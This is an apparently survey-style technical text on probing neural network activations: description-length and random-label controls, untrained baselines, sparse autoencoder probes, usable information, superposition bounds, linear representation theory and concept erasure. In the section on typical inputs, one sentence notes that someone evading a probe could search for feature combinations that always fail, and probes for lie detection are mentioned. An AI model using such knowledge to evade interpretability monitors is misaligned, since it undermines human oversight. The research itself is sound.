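Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activation vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If there are K classes, and the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

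L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1}), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where p_i comes from the probe fitted to the first t_i examples. The first block has no probe to help it, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits.

For example, eight yes-or-no labels can be split into blocks that end at the second, fourth and eighth labels. The table compares a label that a probe learns quickly with one it learns slowly.

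| Labels | Quickly learned | Bits | Slowly learned | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No probe yet | 2.00 | No probe yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | p = 0.8 each | 0.64 | p = 0.5 each | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | p = 0.95 each | 0.30 | p = 0.95 each | 0.30 |
| Total | | 2.94 | | 4.30 |

The final probes are equally good, so an accuracy score would not distinguish the two cases. The code is longer in the second case because the probe needed more examples. Labels that no probe could predict would take at least 8 bits on average to encode.

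Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a large probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before the network adds context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
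| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a real tag can depend on context that layer 0 doesn't have, while a random tag depends only on the word. But the random tags took about 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy also depended on the random seed, while their code lengths always differed clearly.

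The code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, so layer 1 ranks higher by code length, while layer 2 ranks higher by selectivity. The random tags again explain the difference, because their code length grows by 202,000 bits from layer 1 to layer 2, while that of the real tags grows by only 19,000. Description length still depends on the choice of probe, since a different kind of probe would learn at a different speed. But unlike accuracy, it shows when a probe learns slowly and needs a lot of data.

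### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another control keeps the real labels and removes the network's training. Random layers improved probe accuracy in Alain and Bengio's digit network, and they also do in language models. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, probe accuracy on an untrained layer came within 0.3 points of that on ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained one. Random layers help because they mix in neighbouring words. The corresponding code lengths were 462,000, 294,000 and 192,000 bits, which show the benefit of training more clearly than the accuracies.

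The two kinds of control can give conflicting results. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2 without attaching a classifier. They put the sentence and the word in question into the prompt, after a learned prefix of 200 artificial tokens. GPT-2 then had to produce a special token for the right tag. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

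| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained model, prompting did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself. But on the trained model it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, which suggests that it memorises the most. These results conflict because accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. It was lower on the untrained model for every method, as the last column shows. A trained network makes words easy to tell apart, which helps a probe to memorise.

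Li and his co-authors trust the untrained baseline more and conclude that prompting is the more selective method. That is too generous to prompting, because a prefix that gets GPT-2 to produce the correct random tags for three-quarters of the words in new sentences can clearly memorise. As they acknowledge, the prefix may fail on the untrained model simply because it can't steer random layers. An untrained baseline shows what the architecture and the probe can do without training, but not how much the probe memorises from trained activations.

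### What an untrained baseline holds fixed

The baseline isolates the effect of training only if everything else stays the same. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether small language models learn who did what to whom just from predicting text. They trained four models on Wikipedia articles and tested whether a linear readout could find the part of a sentence that answers questions such as "Who took a walk?" The scores are F1 percentages, which measure the overlap between the predicted and correct words.

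| Parameters, without embeddings | Random layers | Trained layers, frozen | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, the frozen layers accounted for 18.6 of the 39.7 points between random layers and full fine-tuning, or 47%. In the smallest model, they accounted for 60%. The contribution of the original training grew with model size, but its share fell because fine-tuning helped large models more.

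The "frozen" condition differed from an ordinary linear probe because the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, also changed during fitting. They were allowed to change because the models had never seen the separator between question and sentence used that way. The random baseline's embeddings could change too, so the gap between the two columns still comes from the trained layers. But part of the gap may come from embeddings that adapted to those layers rather than from role information that was already there. When Griffiths and Musolesi probed the unmodified layers one at a time, using only 500 examples, F1 was between 10% and 26%.

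A linear probe does not always do better on a trained network than on a random one. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could use a convolutional layer's output to reconstruct the small patch of input that the layer reads. They then gave the layer random weights, kept its inputs the same and fitted a new decoder. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less of the input than the random weights in 10 of 13 networks. The difference in R² (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on small images.

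This result is not surprising, because training an image classifier does not require it to preserve everything about its input. A probe for some incidental detail of the input could therefore score higher on an untrained network than on a trained one. Subtracting the untrained network's score would then give a negative number, even though the trained network still encodes the detail.

A small difference from the baseline can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto random weights. In ResNet50, copying the directions the weights respond to raised R² by 0.035, copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often each unit is active lowered it by 0.022. The overall difference in R² between trained and random weights was −0.003.

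### Controls matched to a shortcut

Giving each word a random tag is a good control for part-of-speech probes because their likely shortcut is the word's identity, but other probes need other controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to account for token position. They let Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step and saved each token's activation vector. They then inserted each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They trained a linear probe to predict that outcome from the vector. Across 25 tasks, the probe's average AUROC on new questions was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

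Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating how far along the token was. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore made two sets of control labels:

- In the first, all vectors at the same position get the same random label, so the probe can only succeed by recognising positions.
- In the second, the real labels at each position are shuffled among the questions. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the link between a label and its vector is gone.

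On Llama, control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615 with the first set and 0.552 with the second. Position therefore explains only a little of the 0.84. The real probe beat the shuffled control in all 25 tasks on both models, though on Qwen its AUROC for a task about judging causes was only 0.524.

Shuffling within positions also mixes examples from different questions. If almost any vector can rescue some questions, a probe could learn to recognize those questions and still beat both controls. Ruling this out would require a further control that compares vectors only within the same question.

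### Sparse autoencoders against plain linear probes

Controls matter just as much for claims that a new kind of probe works better. Sparse autoencoders learn dictionary entries called latents, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers therefore hoped that probes built on latents would learn from fewer examples and be less easily misled.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

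The study tested whether a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data would get better test results with autoencoder probes among the options. This avoided favouring the new method by trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that did best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and test results were slightly worse on average. Adding autoencoder probes gave no meaningful gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, plain logistic regression was also better with noisy labels and under distribution shift. One latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French.

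They also showed that a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. When both methods used only the last token, autoencoder probes won 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use all tokens but the baseline still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use all tokens, through a learned weighting.

Later work mostly supports the negative result for classification:

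- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression identified the features with an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because logistic regression learns from the labels and an autoencoder finds its dictionary without them.
- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a new design that beat older autoencoders on one standard benchmark, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.
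- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the dictionary at random values and trained the rest. Probes on five latents then had an accuracy of 0.779, compared with 0.874 for a fully trained autoencoder, even though the random dictionary captured just 27% of the variance in the activations instead of 81%. Much of a latent-based probe's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on having found the right concepts.

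Some studies do report that autoencoder features classify better. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 papers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and noted that positive results on Gemma models came from comparisons with last-token baselines. They warned against attributing the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, because the studies also differ in their models, data and classifiers.

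Latents may still be useful when nobody knows which label to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82 but seemed to respond mainly to punctuation. The dataset's AI-written samples ended with a full stop more often. Ordinary logistic regression relied on punctuation too, but it took a search through 2.8 million tokens of other text to see this. Datasets for lie detection can contain similar shortcuts, and a control with random labels will not expose them, because the shortcuts correlate with the real labels.

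### Controls to report

A claim based on a probe is much easier to judge if it comes with these results:

- accuracy or AUROC on new inputs, with related examples (the same question, topic or source) kept on one side of the split, together with the number of examples and the width of the layer;
- the score from always guessing the most common class, and from a classifier that sees only an obvious shortcut such as the word, the position or the final punctuation mark;
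- the same probe's score on random labels that preserve the most likely shortcut;
- the same probe's score on an untrained copy of the network, with a note of which parts were random and which parts could still change;
- scores for several amounts of fitting data, or a description length, over more than one random seed;
- for any new type of probe, a plain linear probe that has access to the same tokens and labels and received as much tuning.

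## Mathematical results on linear decoding

A network computes each layer from the one before it, so a label Y, the input X and two successive layers H₁ and H₂ form a chain. For such a chain, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information. This seems to conflict with the finding that probes on deeper layers of ResNet-50 did better. Alain and Bengio resolve the conflict by distinguishing the amount of information in a layer from how convenient it is to compute with. Mutual information measures only the amount, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

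### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea of convenience into a number. They first fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an activation vector h and gives a probability to every label. They then define

- H_V(Y | H), the lowest average value of −log₂ f[h](y) that any predictor in V can reach;
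- H_V(Y), the lowest value that predictors in V can reach without seeing h;
- I_V(H → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | H), the V-information.

V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that having h as input can never make the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information is proportional to R² times the variance of the target. The R² scores for places and dates are therefore V-information on a different scale.

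The XOR example shows how V-information can rise with depth. Suppose the four inputs are equally likely and V is the set of logistic probes. On the vector (x1, x2), the best probe gives every input a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit per label, so the V-information is 0. On (x1, x2, x1·x2), a probe can separate the classes with log loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

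Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But its usable information for a realistic reader is close to zero until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that models learn more easily from word embeddings than from counts of short word sequences, although the embeddings add no information.

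A purely linear layer can't raise the V-information for linear probes. If the layer multiplies h by a matrix M, a probe with weights w on the result computes w·(Mh), which equals (Mᵀw)·h. A probe on the earlier layer could already compute that, so any increase must come from a non-linear step such as a ReLU. V-information can fall with depth, and the theory doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall in a given network.

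It is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors with bounded weights and inputs, the error of an estimate from N examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

V-information concerns one label at a time, but a layer has to hold many features at once. It may hold more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the idea that networks store features linearly into two claims. Let z be the list of the m feature values for an input, and let h have d entries.

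- Linear representation: h = Az, so h is the sum z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m. Each feature has its own vector, a column of A.
- Linear accessibility: z ≈ Bᵀh, so a probe with weights b_i recovers each z_i to within some error ε.

Earlier work often treated these claims as equivalent. Under linear representation, the output of probe i is

b_i·h = z_i (b_i·a_i) + the sum of z_j (b_i·a_j) over all other features j

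The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. A good probe needs b_i·a_i close to 1 and b_i·a_j close to 0 for every other feature j. The vectors b_i and a_i can satisfy these conditions without pointing in the same direction. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) recovers "cat" without interference from "happy", because its dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. Using cat's own vector, (1, 0), as the probe would also give 1 for a happy text with no cat in it.

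Garg and colleagues prove by construction that linear decoding can work even when every feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own vector and the vectors of different features are almost parallel. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors and probes have lengths close to 1, each probe has to line up with its feature's vector. A probe's weights can therefore be used to read a feature, but adding them to h may change other features too. In the example, adding (1, −1) to h lowers the reading of the "happy" probe, (0, 1), by 1.

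### Three features in a plane

With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that also appears in small trained networks. The product of any two is −0.5. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and each probe uses its feature's own vector, the readings are:

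| Active features | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.25 correctly identifies the active features when at most two are active. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and every probe outputs 0, just as when none are active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, because h is the same in both.

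The threshold also fails if features vary in strength. With feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, probe 2 outputs −0.1 and misses feature 2. If strengths are never negative and at most two features are active, a non-linear decoder can solve for both strengths exactly, because every point in the plane lies on one of the three directions or between two of them.

An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues stores two on-or-off features in one dimension, as h = z₁ − z₂. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. A decoder that applies a ReLU to h and to −h errs only when both are active, and its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 for p = 0.01. The best linear regression has an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Linear decoding does much better when scored by AUROC. Using h directly to detect the first feature gives an AUROC above 0.99 at p = 0.01,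 because h is highest when only that feature is active.

### How wide a layer must be

The general question is how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. One set of probes must recover the true features on every permitted input, whereas Cover's theorem counts the labellings a probe can fit to arbitrary points.

A non-linear decoder needs d to be only on the order of k·log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable matrices A, including most random ones, this recovers the true feature values.

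Garg and colleagues prove that order k²·log m dimensions are enough to decode m features linearly when at most k are active at once, and that order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. Both bounds omit constant factors that depend on the permitted error ε. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with k than it does for a non-linear decoder.

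The proof that k²·log m is enough uses random vectors. Each entry of A is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, so each feature's vector has length 1. The same vectors serve as probes. For any given pair, the chance that the inner product exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Once d exceeds 4·ln(m)/μ², these chances add up to less than 1 over all pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every inner product within μ. With at most k active features of strength up to 1, the total interference is at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k limits the interference to ε, so any d above 4k²·ln(m)/ε² is enough.

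The lower bound must hold for every choice of A and B. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1.

1. Suppose one row had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of them would have the same sign. Activating those k features would push the reading for feature i off by more than ε even though feature i is absent. A working decoder therefore can't have such a row.
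2. The rank of BᵀA is at most d, because everything passes through d numbers. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a low-rank matrix with a diagonal near 1 must have a large off-diagonal entry. If d is too small, this applies to every group of about m/(4k + 1) features, so each group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, gives the minimum number of interfering pairs overall. It is large enough to force some row to have 2k large entries, which contradicts step 1.

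Adding a threshold or a ReLU to each probe doesn't avoid the bound. Both preserve the order of the scores, so if they can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a plain linear score can too. A network with several layers is less restricted. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out step-by-step non-linear decoding. A model could therefore pack some features too densely for linear probes and still use them in later layers, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

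### Typical inputs and correlated features

The k² bound covers the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. Vompa instead assumes that the features' vectors point in random directions and considers a set of active features chosen without regard to those directions. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel. Each is about 1/√d in size, so k of them add up to about √k/√d, compared with k/√d when they all agree. Keeping the total below ε therefore takes a number of dimensions proportional to k instead of k². Without noise, it is enough that

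d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a million features and an error below 0.5, the two proofs give these sufficient widths:

| Active features | Every combination | A given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,500 | 760 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |

The values in the last column are within the width of many current language models, while those in the middle column soon become impractical. Vompa checked the theory in simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, and a refined estimate of the failure rate became more accurate as failures became rarer. The simulations also used random directions, so they don't test whether trained networks meet the assumption. A trained network's directions are fixed, so a combination that fails once will fail every time. Someone trying to evade a probe could search for such combinations.

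Real features also tend to occur together, and training can use this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", got similar directions, so each helped reconstruct the other. In the extreme case where two features always have the same value, one dimension can store both without error. More generally, if the m features vary in only d independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them from d dimensions. This is consistent with the lower bound, which requires the decoder to handle every combination of features, including ones that never occur.

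In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used its ReLU to remove the interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the arrangement that relies on correlations, because its total squared weight is about d instead of m. In the Wikipedia data, the months formed a circle, as they do in language models, and their correlations followed the same cycle.

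A probe's readout for "Christmas" takes part of its score from "December", so it may work well on ordinary text but worse on a passage about Christmas in July. Good performance on typical data can therefore depend on correlations that a distribution shift would remove.

### The pressure of a linear final layer

The capacity bounds assume that features have directions, but they don't explain why training would produce them. For the last layer of a language model, one explanation starts from the output formula. The probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(h(x)·γ(y)), where γ(y) is the token's vector in the output head. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They call the concept linear if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) −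 γ(man) and all similar differences point in the same direction. The link to probes follows from the formula:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = h(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all the differences share a direction, one weighted sum of h gives the log-odds of the female word for every pair, up to a scale factor. A linear probe can therefore decode the concept.

Changing the concept requires a second direction. Adding it to h raises the odds of female words without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in French. These two directions are like b and a in the capacity results, and they can differ.

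Comparing vectors is difficult because training doesn't fix the angles between them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix M and every h by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves all output probabilities unchanged. This can turn perpendicular directions into nearly parallel ones. It doesn't affect linear decodability, because changing a probe's weights from w to Mw keeps its scores the same. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

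Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it as γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. The matrix M cancels out, so the value is the same for every equivalent version of the model. Multiplying a concept's reading direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the direction for changing that concept.

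In LLaMA-2-7B, gender, plurals, translation and country–capital pairs had linear directions, but part–whole relations did not. The directions for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular, though Lee and colleagues cite later work that weakens this evidence. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and multiplying by the inverse covariance can make the directions for dependent concepts nearly perpendicular too. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method is also limited to two-valued concepts with single-token word pairs.

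In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why the differences become parallel. In their model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token depends on all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open.

Their first theorem assumes that a concept has the same log-odds in every text that leaves it open. The product of h(x) with γ(queen) − γ(king) must then equal its product with γ(woman) − γ(man) for all of those texts. The two vectors can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to h(x) for all of those texts. The assumption holds if concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict for real language. For instance, "The nurse picked up" and "The general picked up" both leave gender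 open, but with different odds.

The second theorem drops this assumption and applies to gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks. Suppose one text determines that a concept is present, another determines that it is absent, and the h vectors for both stay fixed. Learning the token vectors then amounts to fitting a linear classifier to two points. Gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the points with the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair, so the differences between the paired words' token vectors all end up parallel.

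This covers only a simplified part of training, since training a real model changes h and γ together. The theory also assumes that every combination of concepts has its own token, which isn't true of any real vocabulary. But in simulations, linear directions appeared even when the dependencies between concepts were randomly generated, so they don't seem to require the first theorem's strict assumption.

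### Architecture and structure

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linearity doesn't depend on the choice of architecture, but Saurez, Lee and Har argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) that the transformer architecture makes it necessary. Transformers pass information through linear maps, including the output head and the matrices that attention uses to copy content between tokens. If such a map computes a feature as w·h, where h is the hidden state, then two texts with the same value for that feature can have hidden states that differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The feature must therefore occupy the same subspace in every text.

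The proof is valid, but it applies only to features that a linear map can already read, so it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It doesn't explain why a network would make a particular feature readable that way. MLP layers also apply a non-linear function after their first linear map, so a network can use features that no single linear map could recover.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small non-linear network in place of the linear head. The non-linear head got about 95% of held-out problems right, but a linear probe on the same vectors got only about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in the runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle. If the head had been linear, a linear probe could have matched its accuracy by copying it. The result suggests that ordinary training doesn't ensure that a linear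 probe can read the answer when the final layer doesn't require it. However, the experiment used a small model on one task, and it tested for the network's own output, not the unlabelled concepts that auditors usually look for.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks represent each sentence as a sum of products, each combining a vector for a word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The roles are needed because a plain sum of concept vectors would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". If the role vectors are linearly independent, multiplying the sum of products by a suitable vector for "subject" recovers the subject's word vector exactly. This multiplication is linear, so a linear probe can do it.

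The proposed formula accounted for over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models when fitted to sentences of this form. Probes constructed from the fitted formula performed about as well as ordinary trained probes. The sentences all used the same template, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, so it is unclear how well the formula would describe free text. The formula describes the form of the representation but does not explain why training produces it.

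### From the last layer to the middle layers

Lee et al. stress that the theorems of Park et al. and Jiang et al. apply only to the last layer, because both start from the formula that turns h into token probabilities. But many experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where no theorem about the output head applies directly. The residual stream partly connects the theorems to these layers, since the head receives a sum to which every layer has contributed. However, the head does not require a feature to be linear if only later layers use it and it never affects the logits directly.

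Training data may partly explain why linear structure appears. Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that used a linear map to try to predict the final vector for an object, such as a capital city, from the middle-layer vector for its country. This worked for relations whose two sides often appear together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learned both kinds of relation well. Researchers don't yet know whether frequent pairing causes the linear structure, or why that structure is often clearer in the middle of a network than at the end.

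## Intervention experiments: does the network use what a probe reads?

Linear structure in a network's middle layers affects its output only if later layers use it. A probe's score doesn't show whether they do, because a network may encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy deliberately constructed such cases in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. From a large dataset, they selected 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network choose an answer on these pairs, because it never varies. They trained a second network on equally many ordinary pairs and fitted probes for tense to both. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. One type of network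 was a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the words. Its probe accuracies, in per cent, were as follows (guessing scores 50):

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so this result applies to small non-linear probes. They couldn't have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that decide the label in the test sentences did not occur in the fitting data. Most of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

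The rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this information.

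The network trained on ordinary pairs may still use tense. But its probe score would have been about the same either way, so only an intervention can show whether it does.

### Projecting out a direction

An erasure experiment removes a property from the activation vectors, lets the network continue from there and measures how its output changes. Suppose a probe has the weight vector w, scaled to length 1. The part of h that lies along w is (w·h)w, and subtracting it gives

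h′ = h − (w·h)w

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, because w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). No smaller edit would make the sum zero, because any vector u with w·u = 0 is at least |w·(h − u)| = |w·h| away from h, and that is the distance from h to h′.

This disables one probe, but others may still work. In the layer that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probe for "cat" is (1, −1). Projecting it out moves a text about a cat from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which is half the vector for a happy text. If "cat" and "happy" are independent and each applies to half the texts, a new probe on what remains still detects cats with an AUROC of 0.75. Projecting out the new probe too would remove the remaining information about "cat", but it would also remove "happy", because the layer has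 only two dimensions.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats these steps automatically. It fits a linear classifier, projects out the classifier's directions, and fits a new classifier to the result, until the newest one does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Each round can remove one direction per label, so INLP removes dimensions quickly when a property has 41 labels.

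### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer, passed the result to BERT's output layer, and measured how many words it still predicted correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words, a high figure because the input still contained them. The other results, in per cent except for the number of directions, were:

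| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted after erasure | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
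| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but erasing them there did not lower the model's accuracy. In a version of the experiment where the input hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase boundaries from a middle layer lowered accuracy somewhat. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not in the last.

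Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for predicting words (rank correlation about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). With only six properties, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their measure of importance, the loss of word-prediction accuracy, also depends on how many of the vector's 768 dimensions INLP removed. If importance is instead measured as the loss beyond that caused by removing random directions, the same figures give a correlation of 0.58, which isn't significant either. The phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the network uses the property, but six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general.

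### What closed-form erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method that needs no repetition. It relies on a theorem that linear probes cannot beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector.

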